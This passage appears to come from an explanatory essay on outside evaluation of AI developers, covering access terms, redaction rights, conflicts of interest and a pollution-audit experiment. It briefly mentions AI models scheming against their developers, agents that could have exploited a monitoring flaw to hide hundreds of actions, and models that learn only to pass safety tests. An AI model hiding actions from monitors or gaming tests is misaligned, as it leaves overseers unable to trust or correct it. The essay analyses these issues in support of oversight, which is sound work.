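If the companies with the worst results tend to leave silently, a report on those that remain will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence in the report is true. The option to leave unnoticed also gives companies that stay a strong bargaining position over what to show the evaluator, because they would lose little by leaving.

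METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced the design, including the offer of a silent exit. It also maintains that the pilot involved more direct access to non-public information, and more editorial independence, than earlier outside evaluations. Some of the four companies might never have agreed to an untried process without the option to leave quietly. METR could remove most of the problem next time by announcing the participants on the first day, though fewer companies might then be willing to join.

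METR's next major look inside OpenAI was much narrower. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, and no other outside group investigated. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed in advance. They had internal records of the incident but could not query the main model involved, so they could not run their own tests on it.

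### The September pledge and the dismissals

Altman's promise of 12 September went much further. He said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been the technical point of contact for METR and Redwood Research. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

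Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had once needed the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access. All three dispute OpenAI's explanation, and Balesni called it a pretext.

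OpenAI replied that the three had more than once broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. A research leader wrote in a memo to staff, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published details of what it thinks each person did. It may have good reasons for withholding them. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the AI blogger thezvi, who is highly sceptical of the company, accepts that legal, ethical and practical obstacles could keep it from explaining even a justified dismissal.

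The dispute matters for access whoever is right, because evaluators learn little from employees who are afraid to talk to them. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. They urged OpenAI not to use it as an excuse to abandon its commitment to embedded evaluators, and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Clear rules would help even if OpenAI's account is correct, since other employees could see what their colleagues had done wrong and avoid it.

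### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's October arrangement with METR comes closer to the highest level of access. It gives a six-person METR team access close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff. In November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had found the company's February report unconvincing on this subject. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that can build more powerful AI on its own, and that it led to calls for regulation.

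OpenAI announced the first phase of its own programme on 16 November. It signed agreements with four organisations, each with a particular task, rather than giving one team general access. Most of the work concerns alignment, or whether models behave as their developers intend. Much of the material is checkpoints, versions of a model saved partway through training. The table follows OpenAI's descriptions, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

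| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data and test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) to date | Relevant checkpoints, records of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
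| Transluce | Assess the quality and coverage of the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development | Selected released and unreleased models, the tests and their results, safety documents, and some researchers |
| Goodfire | Help to monitor and debug training runs | The models' internals, which it analyses with its own software |

OpenAI also said that it had preliminarily agreed to a broader METR assessment of its monitoring, though the two had not settled the scope. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and both sides intend to follow it with a second of about eight weeks in early 2027, with access to more models. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so thezvi thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

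Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, has described its terms of access in the most detail. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six people from Apollo would work within OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". They would investigate whether training encourages models to subvert controls, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do so when OpenAI uses them internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

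The Apollo researchers' access at OpenAI is limited to agreed claims, specific models and set periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable.

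OpenAI also chooses which of its employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. NPR reports that if anyone else at OpenAI approaches the evaluators, the company must be involved before they have a substantive conversation. Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

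Critics also object to the choice of tasks. thezvi points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents and proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI acknowledged that the agreed scope was narrower. The three dismissed researchers see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalled that, in his last week at the company, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access that Altman's promise should have made unnecessary.

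OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said evaluators can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use". The table partly supports her claim, because few outsiders have seen training records and unreleased checkpoints on this scale. Some employees may also like having approved contacts, because those on the list know they are allowed to talk.

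But this is not employee-like access, since employees can usually message a colleague without first asking whether that colleague is on a list. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeping its commitments under the White House Accord, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, and welcomes it as a first step. The accord is much easier to meet than Altman's pledge because it asks only for an outside check that existing controls work as intended.

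By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public over what they had agreed. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give, and said the company was disappointed by an attempt to influence its decisions while talks continued. Nightingale judged the access insufficient to assess the claims Apollo is supposed to examine. Transluce has also said that its own pilot fell short of employee-level access, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

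Chen's word "initial" leaves room for OpenAI to widen the access later, but the quarrel illustrates how a developer can narrow an evaluation after announcing it. OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" data, and both words are open to interpretation. Apollo's main protection is OpenAI's agreement that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls an essential part of the pilot. Apollo could therefore disclose restrictions that OpenAI places on the evaluators.

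### Government institutes

Some evaluators that depend on developers' consent are government bodies. The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that works on measurement and technical standards. Both test advanced models and get non-public access to them by agreement with developers.

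The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute. In 2024, OpenAI said it would give the institute early access to its next frontier model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. The company had no legal duty to do so, and the executive order of June 2026 left such access voluntary. The British institute also has no statutory right to demand a model, but European Union regulators have the legal power to require access.

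Refusing a government institute may still be riskier for a developer than refusing a nonprofit, because the government also buys AI products and writes the rules for them. A developer that refused might face stricter legislation or lose public contracts. The risk depends on who is in office and how much they care about AI safety, which can change at the next election.

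## What evaluators may publish, and what developers can remove

An evaluator's reputation depends on what it publishes, however much it sees, because the public has nothing else to judge it by. Suppose two evaluators each spend three months inside a company and then publish only the sentence "The risk is low." One did careful work, while the other accepted whatever the staff said. Readers can't tell them apart, so the careful evaluator earns no extra trust and the careless one is unlikely to lose any. In the reputation condition, secrecy lowers q, the chance that poor or dishonest work is discovered.

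Developers have some secrets worth keeping, and agreements for non-public access generally let them keep some. But the agreements differ in how much a developer can withhold and in whether readers find out that something was withheld.

### Forms of control

A *veto* lets a developer stop a report from appearing. METR (2026) disclosed a similar power in a note on its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. OpenAI may have approved it unchanged, but readers can't know whether it would have approved a more damaging version. If a developer vetoes a whole report, the public may never learn that the report existed.

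A *redaction right* lets the developer remove certain kinds of information from an evaluator's report, and its effect depends on how broadly the contract defines them. A developer that can remove only instructions for making a pathogen would have to leave in most findings about the company, but one that can remove anything non-public could cut nearly everything the evaluator learned through inside access.

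Redactions can mislead even when every remaining sentence is true. Suppose six pieces of an evaluator's evidence suggest that a model is dangerous and four suggest that it is safe. If the developer removes four of the six as trade secrets, readers see two pieces of evidence for danger and four for safety.

During a *comment period*, the developer reads a draft and suggests changes, but the evaluator decides whether to make them. Formally, this is the developer's weakest control over publication, and it helps catch errors. In practice, the developer's influence depends on how much the evaluator fears annoying it.

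The evaluator may also have a *right to disclose redactions*, meaning it can tell readers that the developer removed something and whether it mattered. Readers need to know about a redaction to be suspicious of it, just as Milgrom's buyer could be suspicious of a silent salesman only because she knew he was holding something back. Many redactions are trivial, so it helps a good deal if the evaluator can say which ones affected its conclusions.

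METR and Redwood Research lacked this right when they reviewed OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, in a pilot that ran from 21 July to 11 August. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions, though they expected more transparency in future evaluations. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed anything important from it.

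Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI helps readers understand what it could not examine. Readers would also need to know what it examined but could not publish.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, is the clearest example of how redaction affects a report. METR wanted to find out how much AI systems are speeding up the development of better ones. A large speedup could allow dangerous capabilities to appear with little warning.

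METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their combined effort at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The project began well before Amodei's September pledge and was separate from the embedded evaluations that followed the pledge.

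METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR estimated that, on this index, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

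That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

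METR also listed reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The index concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, so it could exaggerate progress on vaguer work. Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and the index had sometimes understated the models' real-world effects.

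The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) was not responsible. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Staff surveys helped little. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated, on average, that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That is hard to reconcile with the company moving only twice as fast, unless people overestimate their own gains or something other than staff effort limits progress.

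METR also saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power, that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it was not confident about this, because its view had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the public version. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but it wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

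METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and notes elsewhere in the report describe every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can therefore see where evidence is missing, and a legislator would know what to ask for. But METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had told it to remove.

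The public can see the 1.9 estimate, its interval and the results of several alternative methods, so a sceptic has some basis for challenging it. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). The public therefore has to take METR's word on whether the acceleration will continue, a question on which METR had repeatedly changed its mind.

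METR could be honest and still misjudge this evidence, because honest experts disagreed about it. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also mentions disagreements within METR's team. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

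Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the redactions on the day of publication, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reproduces. He accepted that Anthropic had "redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would reveal commercially sensitive information and might show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right trade-off, though it was still weighing the pros and cons. Anthropic also planned to publish its own analysis.

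His safety argument is unusually strong here. A trade secret is often incidental to the risk an evaluator is studying, but a method that makes AI research much faster is itself the source of the risk. However, the commercial argument would justify the same cuts, so outsiders can't tell which passages Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month and had a great deal to lose by helping its rivals.

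Anthropic received bad publicity despite the redactions. METR reported that the company had roughly doubled its pace, less than two months after its chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration overall, and thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

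METR could judge the public version because Anthropic had also given it a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly exceed a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

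Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, so it was hardly a lie. But it would have left readers more confident than the company's own analysis justified. An outsider could correct that impression only if they had seen both versions and were allowed to discuss the difference.

### Judging a redaction

METR's disclosure right lets it tell readers whether a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but this doesn't show whether the redaction was justified. A developer might have a good reason to remove a crucial fact, such as a working method for disabling a safeguard, and no good reason to remove a minor one.

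Readers also can't judge how much a developer is withholding by counting redactions, because a developer can avoid redactions by writing a vague report. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February risk report, even though the report relied heavily on non-public evidence. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate.

METR applied the same test in the November companion review as in its larger assessment, and described all the redactions that were important to its conclusions. It has somewhat better terms for its embedded work at Anthropic. Anthropic can require only narrow redactions, and Reuters reports that METR can publicly question them without revealing what they conceal. METR could therefore say that a redaction was unjustified as well as important. But it could not give its full reasons, so readers would have to decide whether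 to believe METR or Anthropic.

### Editing to preserve access

Developers can also influence a report without removing anything. OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood Research's report on the July break-in at Hugging Face. Reuters reports that the two groups also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings.

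Some of these edits were probably improvements, since OpenAI's staff knew the systems and could spot confusing passages. But emphasis affects what readers learn. Journalists and legislators will see a fact in the opening paragraph of a long report, but almost nobody may see it if it is in an appendix.

METR and Redwood worried that developers might stop inviting outside evaluators in after serious incidents, and said this risk had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. Earlier in the year, METR had similarly admitted that its need for good working relationships influenced the design of its four-company pilot.

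In the reputation condition, this is A, what the evaluator loses if the developer stops cooperating, and it can affect a report even if the contract gives the developer no say over the wording. The evaluators also had a reason beyond self-interest, because the public might learn less overall if a harsh report led every developer to refuse the next investigation. However, an evaluator could use the same reasoning to soften almost any report, and readers can't measure how much was softened. METR and Redwood at least warned readers that they had softened theirs.

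### The October negotiations

In September, the developers had promised evaluators more freedom than this. Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". In October, Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies had been seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish and were still asking for strict editorial control on 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

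The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. One source said the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The second measure would limit leaks, but it would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single developer in a field with only a handful of developers.

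Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published. For new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other.

OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood had not been free to disclose this in their review of OpenAI's monitoring that summer. Reuters also saw a contract already in use, from a developer it did not name, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

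Evaluators had issued their own minimum conditions in a public September letter signed by more than 200 researchers. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced three tiers of access with different publication rights. According to Reuters, evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR, in the third tier, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. It is reviewing the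 chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards.

The table compares these terms with those of the other evaluations.

| Work | What the developer could block or remove | What the evaluator could tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The whole post, since OpenAI had to approve it | That OpenAI had to approve the post |
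| METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Sensitive information, from what was already only a broad summary | That OpenAI had a redaction right, but not what use it made of it |
| METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, published in November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Anthropic's first tier | The whole report, since Anthropic has to approve it | Not announced |
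| Anthropic's second and third tiers | Second tier: redactions, with no approval needed; third tier: narrowly defined redactions only | That it disputes a redaction, without revealing the contents |

One sensible reason to start new evaluators in the first tier is that they may not know which details are dangerous, and a mistake about biological weapons could be serious. But new evaluators also have the most to prove, and they can't easily build a reputation for candour if the company they examine has to approve their reports. They also know that the same company will decide whether to promote them, so even an evaluator that never softens its reports would have trouble convincing readers of that.

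### Whether the evidence should be public

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can because the science is immature. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Companies' safety claims are also mostly too vague to prove or disprove.

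She therefore thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. The field most needs much more concrete evidence about the risk and how companies manage it. Outside investigators should form hypotheses and look for ways to test them, as scientists do. Readers would still have to trust an evaluator to report honestly what it saw, but they could judge its conclusions for themselves.

Investors accept a financial auditor's opinion without reading the client's ledgers, partly because accountants share detailed rules about what counts as a sale or a debt. AI evaluators have no such rules for calling a risk "low", so their verdicts depend much more on personal judgement.

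Cotra expects three benefits from publishing evidence. Companies could copy one another's safety methods, which are socially and legally difficult to share in private. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards, and would probably balance safety and speed differently because they gain less from speed. Readers could judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. This third benefit would fix the weakness in the reputation model, since better evidence raises q for a careless or dishonest evaluator.

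Cotra concedes that trade secrets and limited staff time make complete openness impossible. METR and Redwood, for example, published an appendix on their methods with the Hugging Face report, but not their prompts or code. She still thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. METR acknowledged that its assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks after her essay, fell well short of that standard.

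McCandlish's roadmap argument directly challenges the first benefit Cotra describes. Cotra wants companies to publish enough detail for competitors to reproduce their safety work. Wide copying is mostly good if the detail is about how to monitor an AI agent, but it could bring the danger sooner if the detail is about how to train a stronger model in half the time. Her case for openness is therefore stronger for evidence about safeguards than for evidence about what makes AI research faster.

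Evidence about safeguards can also help attackers. Reuters reports that METR and Redwood, in their review of OpenAI's monitoring, found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. Publishing instructions for exploiting it before OpenAI had fixed it would have been reckless. But this is more a reason to delay publication than to keep the details secret permanently, and the US audit regulator already delays publishing some of its criticisms to give accounting firms time to improve. OpenAI said it had since patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Once someone has verified them, there is much less reason to withhold the details.

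Trade secrets usually stay valuable for longer, so delaying publication helps less. A developer could instead publish ranges rather than exact figures, or let a second group of experts read the unredacted report and say publicly whether they agree with it. Neither would satisfy Cotra completely, but a second opinion would test the evaluator's judgement without giving competitors the evidence. thezvi goes further and suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for METR's full report. Without a subpoena, a second group could read the report only with the developer's consent, and the developer could choose experts it expected to be sympathetic.

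## Who pays, chooses and staffs the evaluator

A developer that can pick a sympathetic expert has less need to redact what the expert writes. Choosing the evaluator is one of four sources of influence over the evaluator. The four are easy to confuse because the same contract often creates several of them.

The most familiar way an evaluator depends on a developer is through *fees*. If the developer pays, a harsh report can cost the evaluator money. The developer may also control *selection*, deciding who does the work even when somebody else pays for it. An evaluator that already has access depends on *continued access*, since it needs the developer to keep answering questions and to invite it back. Evaluators and developers also draw on a *shared pool of staff and donors*. A researcher may have come from the developer or hope to work there, and a donor may own part of the developer.

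Removing one of these leaves the others in place. In the earlier example, an evaluator had a reputation worth 10 and stood to lose 6 if the developer stopped cooperating, so it was better off reporting honestly only if the chance of exposure was above 60%. Suppose that fees make up 2 of the 6, and a charity takes over paying them. The evaluator now stands to lose 4, and the threshold falls to 40%. That is an improvement, but an evaluator that put the chance of exposure at 30% would still do better to keep quiet.

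This calculation covers only part of the effect of a shared hiring pool. It includes job offers, because a developer can withdraw them. But people who trained in the same places may also share assumptions about which risks matter, and they can overlook a problem without feeling pressure to hide it. That makes evaluators less likely to find problems, and no rule about payment can fix it.

### The Gujarat experiment

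The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from audits of factory pollution in Gujarat, a state in western India. Under a scheme that began with a court order in 1996, many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid it directly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half the plants, chosen at random, under new rules for two years and kept the rest under the existing ones.

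The new rules changed four things:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant no longer had a choice.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the back-checks.

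The technical staff also took readings at plants under the old rules, which let the researchers compare reported pollution with actual pollution in both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid matter in smoke), while the technical staff found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, as one would expect if they were writing down whatever number would pass.

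Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old rules were false passes, showing a plant within the limit when it was over. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to give a false pass, which would cut the rate to roughly 6%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so their honesty evidently depended a good deal on the terms of the job.

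Plants under the new rules then cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical distance between a plant and the average, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

Every plant in the new system got the random assignment, the central payment and the back-checks together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Auditors may have become honest because the plant could no longer sack them, or they might have done so under the old contracts once they knew that somebody might repeat their readings. The incentive pay started a year later, so its timing gives some evidence of its effect, but by then the auditors had also had a year to learn that the back-checks were real.

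The back-checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit, but two evaluators who disagree about whether a model might deceive its developers have no such limit to refer to, and the model may have changed between their visits. Gujarat's auditors also did not have to negotiate for entry, because the law required the audits, and the regulator could close plants that broke the rules. The experiment therefore supports choosing and paying auditors independently in a setting where the law already provided for access and penalties. Without similar legal backing, an AI developer could refuse to admit an evaluator assigned to it by lottery.

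### Donations, fees and a business partner

METR has gone furthest in refusing developers' money, and has not accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with some money from the UK AI Security Institute and a small amount of income from a contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026, METR reported commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months, so it could probably keep operating after a dispute with any one developer.

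METR's rules on donations have become stricter. In an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its founder, writing as elizabethbarnes, said METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR now cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading developers.

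But companies still give METR what it calls "significant free tokens", which let it run their models without charge. According to NPR, METR disclosed in one report that these tokens and its work on non-public models give it an incentive to keep a "cordial relationship" with the companies. Donations could pay for the tokens, but they couldn't replace access to the non-public models.

Critics also question who provides the money. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Both statements can be true, since an investor in Anthropic need not be one of its executives.

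Apollo Research takes the opposite view of fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that a healthy evaluation industry should pay evaluators fairly, and says that Apollo generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses work where the pay depends on the result. It also refuses other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and removes anyone with a financial interest in a company from that company's evaluation.

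These rules deal well with outright bribes, but they can't stop a developer from rewarding a lenient report with another contract, because the second contract need not mention the first. Apollo Research also worked with OpenAI, the company it is now examining, before the current pilot, when they tested a training method meant to prevent scheming. That experience must help the team know where to look, but it also means Apollo may judge methods it helped to refine.

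The largest paid arrangement is between Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting company. Anthropic announced on 18 September 2026 that Accenture would provide its first embedded evaluators, led by Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic said it would fund Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, but that the money should come from "pooled or government sources" in the long term.

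Accenture also helps to sell Anthropic's products. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming a business group, with a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. According to NPR, the companies' press releases on the evaluation work did not address the potential conflict of interest, and when NPR asked Accenture about it, Accenture referred NPR to those releases.

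The fees may be a smaller worry than the business Accenture has built on selling Claude. Even if Anthropic's entire $1 billion went to Accenture, that would average $200 million a year, a tiny share of Accenture's roughly $70 billion in annual revenue. Accenture could afford to lose Anthropic as a client, much as the Orthodox Union could afford to lose a food manufacturer. But a finding that Claude is unsafe would also make Claude harder to sell, and the managers who run that business have more to lose than Accenture as a whole. This was probably the trouble at Arthur Andersen, which earned millions from consulting for Enron on top of its audit fees.

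### The open letter and the rules on conflicts

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published its letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in September, on the day of the Accenture announcement. More than 100 people had signed it when it was published, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the number later passed 200.

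The letter's signatories wanted evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". At a minimum, a developer should not own or govern its evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any payment depend on the findings. Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic looks like a clear breach of the second condition. The signatories did not object to fees in themselves, so Apollo's usual terms would meet these conditions.

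The signatories asked each developer to embed several organisations with different expertise, and to let them say where their conclusions differ. One friendly evaluator would then have less influence, although the developer would still choose all of them. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that experts remain concerned about developers choosing their own evaluators. The signatories also wanted evaluators protected from retaliation. This included protection from lawsuits and funding arrangements that would keep an evaluator in business after an unflattering report, but they didn't say who should provide the money.

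Many of the signatories run or work for evaluation organisations that could get more work if developers accept embedded evaluation. But the conditions would also restrict those organisations, and the signatories described embedded evaluation as a complement to broader outside scrutiny.

The letter cites a more detailed standard, AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. It includes a checklist of working conditions and conflicts of interest that an evaluator fills in and publishes. Under AEF-1, the developer must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose certain shareholdings. On the checklist, the evaluator also states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors.

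*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that the word "simultaneously" excludes many competing interests. Someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

His examples come from real evaluations. When METR assessed Anthropic's research speed, one member of its team was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No". METR disclosed the talks even though the question did not require it to, so a careful reader could take them into account. Another researcher moved from OpenAI to METR and contributed to the report on METR's four-company pilot, which covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist did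 not mention the researcher's earlier job.

Competitors can also have an interest in a bad result. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now one of the four organisations embedded at OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from working at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

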